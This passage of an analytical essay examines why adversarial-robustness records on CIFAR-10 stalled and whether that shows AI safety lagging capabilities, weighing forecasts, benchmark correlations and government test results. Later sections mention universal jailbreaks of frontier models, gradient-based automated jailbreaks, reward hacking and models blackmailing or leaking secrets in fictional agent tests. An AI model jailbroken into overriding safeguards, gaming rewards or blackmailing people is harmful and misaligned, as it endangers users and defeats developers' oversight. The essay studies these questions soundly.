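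The amount of computation required is also well measured. Bartoldson and colleagues count it in forward passes, each one run of an image through the network. An ordinary training step takes about three passes, while an adversarial one takes about 27: twenty for ten attack steps, one to get the network's scores for the unaltered image, and six for the final loss and weight update. This ninefold increase is a serious obstacle for a university group, but less so for a large company. By the standard estimate for language models, training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, released in 2023, took about 4 × 10²² operations, so the record CIFAR-10 run took only a few percent as many. Companies could have paid for larger runs. They may have seen little value in a better score on tiny pictures, but there is no direct evidence for that.

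Loss of clean accuracy is also well documented, but it is a less convincing cause. The best ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 scores 99.50%, and *VanillaBench* finds that the 98 robust models average 12.0 points less. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, they average 7.6 points less. If this trade-off were holding the record back, clean accuracy should have fallen as the record rose. Instead, it rose with every record, from 92.23% to 93.68%. The best robust network misclassifies 2,629 images under attack, but only 632 of them without an attack. Lower clean accuracy may have discouraged companies from using robust models, and so reduced interest in the research, but that is conjecture.

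Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a more fundamental cause, a mismatch between how networks and people perceive images. They study the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from random noise and adjust it until the network is confident enough. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy, using the participation ratio:

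$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one direction. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary in only one direction, and 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction available to a CIFAR-10 image. It is about 10 for real images of a class and about 3,060 for an ordinary network's samples. The network's cat samples therefore spread through nearly the whole space, and any picture of a dog is close to an image that the network would classify as a cat with high confidence.

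Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones tended to have fewer dimensions. The most robust still had about 250, far more than real images have. A few samples from the network of Peng and colleagues looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, whereas those from an ordinary network looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues also derived a formula for a simplified case in which the set is an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to the maximum, its expected squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50.

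The dimensions are measurements, but the claim that they cause the weakness is still a hypothesis. The causal argument covers only the ellipsoid, and the experiment did not test whether reducing a network's dimension improves its robustness. The sampling method could also produce some of the correlation. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to the starting noise, so its samples remain almost random and vary in nearly every direction. A robust network requires larger changes, which may be similar across samples. In that case, the dimension would partly be another measure of robustness rather than an explanation for it.

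Another possible cause is that researchers moved to language models, but none of these studies measures that shift. It is unlikely to explain much of the June 2022 shortfall, because ChatGPT came out only that November and the record rose by seven points in the next year and a half. The shift fits the period since April 2024 better, as the leaderboard has no models from 2025 or 2026. But researchers may have stopped because gaining another point had become too expensive, or they may have continued without submitting their models, as the 76.4% result suggests. A yearly count of robustness papers and the models they study would help separate these possibilities.

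## Does the shortfall show that safety lags behind capabilities?

### Steinhardt's inference

In the July 2022 post, Steinhardt read the shortfall as a possible sign about AI safety in general. The argument runs as follows:

1. On the three capability benchmarks, progress was faster than the forecasters had expected.
2. On the robustness benchmark, progress was slower than they had expected.
3. Adversarial robustness is a safety property.
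4. Capabilities may therefore be progressing quickly while safety properties progress slowly.

Steinhardt hedged the conclusion, calling the result "somewhat worrying" and writing that it "suggests" this contrast between safety and capabilities. Few people would deny that robustness matters for safety, at least in systems that someone has a reason to attack. But the evidence compares results with forecasts, while the conclusion is about how fast the field moves. The conclusion also generalizes from one benchmark to safety properties as a whole, and from ten months to a continuing trend.

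### How others used the result

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people estimated the chances of catastrophes from AI, nuclear weapons and other causes. They worked in teams, each of which wrote up its members' main arguments. One team argued that safety research was not keeping pace with capabilities, and cited the Hypermind result as an "isolated, but illustrative" data point. The team described CIFAR-10 as the only benchmark in Hypermind's contest even somewhat related to AI safety.

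Hadshar quotes this passage in a footnote to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?*, which the institute co-authored. It appears there among the arguments for expecting advanced AI to be misaligned, meaning it would pursue goals its makers did not intend. Other teams argued that safety was a growing field and that AI systems might help with it. The phrase is therefore one team's view, not the institute's.

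Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, made a stronger version of the claim in 2024. He was responding to *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted superintelligent AI within years and argued that the US government should lead its development. Bensinger replied that this plan needed rapid breakthroughs from a field with no record of producing them. As support, he wrote that forecasters had found recent progress on safety and robustness surprisingly slow, and progress on capabilities surprisingly fast. When a reader asked to see the safety predictions, another reader could find only the XPT footnote and the Steinhardt post it drew on, and Bensinger confirmed that he had meant that post.

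The claim covered several safety properties over several years, but it rested on a single question at one date. It was also out of date, because the CIFAR-10 record had passed 70.4% in February 2023. The XPT team wrote before then, and it had at least labelled its evidence as isolated.

### Expectations and speed

Progress can fall short of a forecast because the field moved slowly or because the forecasters expected too much. If the Hypermind group had predicted no change, the CIFAR-10 result would have matched their forecast exactly, even though robustness research would have been just as slow.

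Forecasters also overshoot on subjects that have nothing to do with AI safety. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 XPT questions to resolve. As in Steinhardt's contest, participants underestimated AI on MATH and MMLU. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but the superforecasters, whom the institute had recruited for their strong records, had given it only a 2.3% chance of doing so by then. But they were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that extended the current trend and one that predicted no change, which would have been right about CIFAR-10.

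A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, shows the same mixture within AI capabilities. Its 421 respondents predicted how high scores would be by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the survey, lists the starting scores, median forecasts and results for five benchmarks. The last column here divides the actual gain by the predicted gain:

| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Share of predicted gain |
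|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |

The top score on SWE-bench Verified fell seven points short of the forecast, a larger miss than the 3.8 points on CIFAR-10. Measured from 71.7%, the record after OpenAI's o3 model, the gain was only 56% of what was predicted. But the score rose by 26 points over the whole year, so it would be strange to conclude that AI coding was lagging. The respondents had given sensible reasons for a high forecast, including that companies optimised their models for this benchmark and that scores usually climb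 fast once they start to rise. Epoch AI found the overestimate slightly puzzling and thought it might be chance.

On Cybench, some respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because these might draw scrutiny, and some did not extrapolate the existing trend. Such errors come from the forecasters' reasoning and are weak evidence of whether a benchmark concerns safety. The surprise may still matter for safety, because attackers can use the skills that Cybench tests.

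However, Steinhardt's argument can be made without the forecasts, because the CIFAR-10 record did not change between the opening of the contest and June 2022, while the MATH record rose by 43 points.

It also holds regardless of the units used, because robust accuracy did not rise at all. The units do affect comparisons of the sizes of the two misses. A point of MATH accuracy and a point of robust accuracy represent different amounts of work, and the last few points on a benchmark are often the hardest. Robust accuracy may also have a ceiling near 90%. So the 37.6-point miss on MATH was not necessarily ten times as large as the 3.8-point miss on CIFAR-10.

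The units do matter after 2022. From June 2022 to April 2024, researchers removed about 21% of the errors that the best CIFAR-10 network made under attack. In the contest's first ten months, language models removed about 47% of the errors on MATH. Those figures favour Steinhardt's view only if the remaining errors on the two tests are equally hard to remove, which nobody has shown.

### One benchmark and ten months

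Only one of the four benchmarks was about safety, so coincidence is a serious possibility. If exactly one benchmark was going to fall short for reasons unrelated to safety, there was a one in four chance that it would be the robustness benchmark.

More recent work shows how a small sample can mislead. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026; not the team that set the 2023 CIFAR-10 record) compared safety tests for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, in *Safety, or Just Capability?* In one test, R-Judge, a model judges whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Another, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task a model completes when asked. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising harmless records as harmless tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64. This looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models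 the correlation was +0.02, and a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Even a long and reliable series of CIFAR-10 results would describe only one part of safety. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They checked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same concept, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, ranked the models similarly. For safety concepts, the agreement was often weak. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

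In one extreme case from Wang and colleagues' results, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but the worst score for recognising harmless records, correctly clearing only 4% of them. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model finishes, so a model can score well either by refusing or by failing at the task. If a model's results can differ this much between such closely related tests, a test of image classifiers is a weak guide to whether language models refuse dangerous requests or tell the truth.

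This objection limits how far the result generalises, but it doesn't make CIFAR-10 irrelevant. Robustness would be a particularly informative benchmark if it measured something that general improvements in AI don't provide.

### Does robustness follow from capability?

There are plausible arguments both for and against the idea that robustness improves with intelligence. One might expect a superintelligent system not to mistake a frog for a truck because of changes too small to notice. But people are intelligent and still fall for optical illusions, and attackers become more capable along with the systems they attack. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) list several such arguments, conclude that they are a poor guide, and measure the relationship instead.

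For 26 chat models, they combined the results of 12 capability benchmarks into one score, weighted so that it varied as much as possible across the models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher values always meant safer. For image classifiers, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

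| Robustness test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-A: unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers find them hard | +97.9% |
| ANLI: text questions that people wrote to fool older models | +81.5% |
| ImageNet under PGD, with a budget of 8/255 | −41.8% |
| Chat models against human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Chat models against two kinds of automated jailbreak | −42.8% and −28.4% |

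The difficult photographs and questions had become ordinary capability tests, unlike tests of resistance to small perturbations and to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give a response its developer trained it to refuse. The more capable models tended to be somewhat less resistant to these attacks. This supports treating CIFAR-10 robustness as separate from capability, as does the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, which is highly accurate but has no resistance to attack.

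The negative correlation for images does not mean that capability damages robustness. All 63 classifiers were adversarially trained, and there can be a tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness among such models at any one time. But each new robustness record on CIFAR-10 has also come with higher clean accuracy.

*Safetywashing* also shows how much Steinhardt's conclusion depended on the choice of benchmark. ETHICS, a test of everyday moral knowledge, had an 82.2% correlation with capability, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had an 81.2% correlation. If the contest had used either to represent safety, progress would probably have been fast, driven by the same improvements that raised MMLU scores. Ren and colleagues would not have accepted that as good news. Their title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains, and they want safety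 research to improve what general progress leaves behind. By that standard robustness was a good choice, but choosing it also made slow progress more likely.

Later studies confirm that the answer depends on the measure. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models use harmful tools when acting as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general quality and safety. Wang and colleagues measured capability by combining scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across 21 models, capability had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, so more capable models tended to do worse. On R-Judge, the correlation with MMLU was strong (+0.71) when the score gave equal weight to unsafe and harmless records, but weak (+0.16) when it counted only the harmless ones.

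*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by an alignment researcher, is more optimistic. It reports that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, on several measures including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. But it lists adversarial robustness among the unsolved problems, along with dishonesty and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task. Steinhardt's contrast therefore fits robustness better than it fits safety properties as a whole.

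### From small pictures to language models

CIFAR-10 is very different from the systems that now cause most concern. An attacker on CIFAR-10 may make only tiny changes to an image, whereas someone attacking a chat model can write whatever they like. Misclassifying a CIFAR-10 image also harms nobody. Slow progress on CIFAR-10 therefore need not predict slow progress on protecting products that more than a billion people use.

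The best reply is that far more capable systems are still vulnerable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two years of government tests on leading models. The testers found that every system they examined had universal jailbreaks, which override safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. Ren and colleagues had already noted a technical parallel, since one of their automated jailbreaks uses gradients to choose its text much as PGD uses them to alter pixels. If robustness came automatically with intelligence, years of rapid capability gains would have removed the weakness.

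The same tests also showed improvement. According to Computer Weekly, the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over multiple model generations, though protection still differed widely between systems. The UK AI Security Institute reports that performance in some capability areas was doubling every eight months. The two rates can't be meaningfully compared, because an attacker's time and a capability test score have no common unit, just as MATH and CIFAR-10 scores have none. Even if jailbreak time rose from, say, ten minutes to five hours, which is almost five doublings, that would not show that safeguards were improving faster than capabilities.

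*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* judges progress in safety against what is at stake rather than against progress in capabilities, and concludes that it is too slow. More capable systems can do more damage when their safeguards fail, so they need stronger protection. A safeguard that takes an expert several hours to break may put off a casual user, but it would not stop a criminal group or a hostile government.
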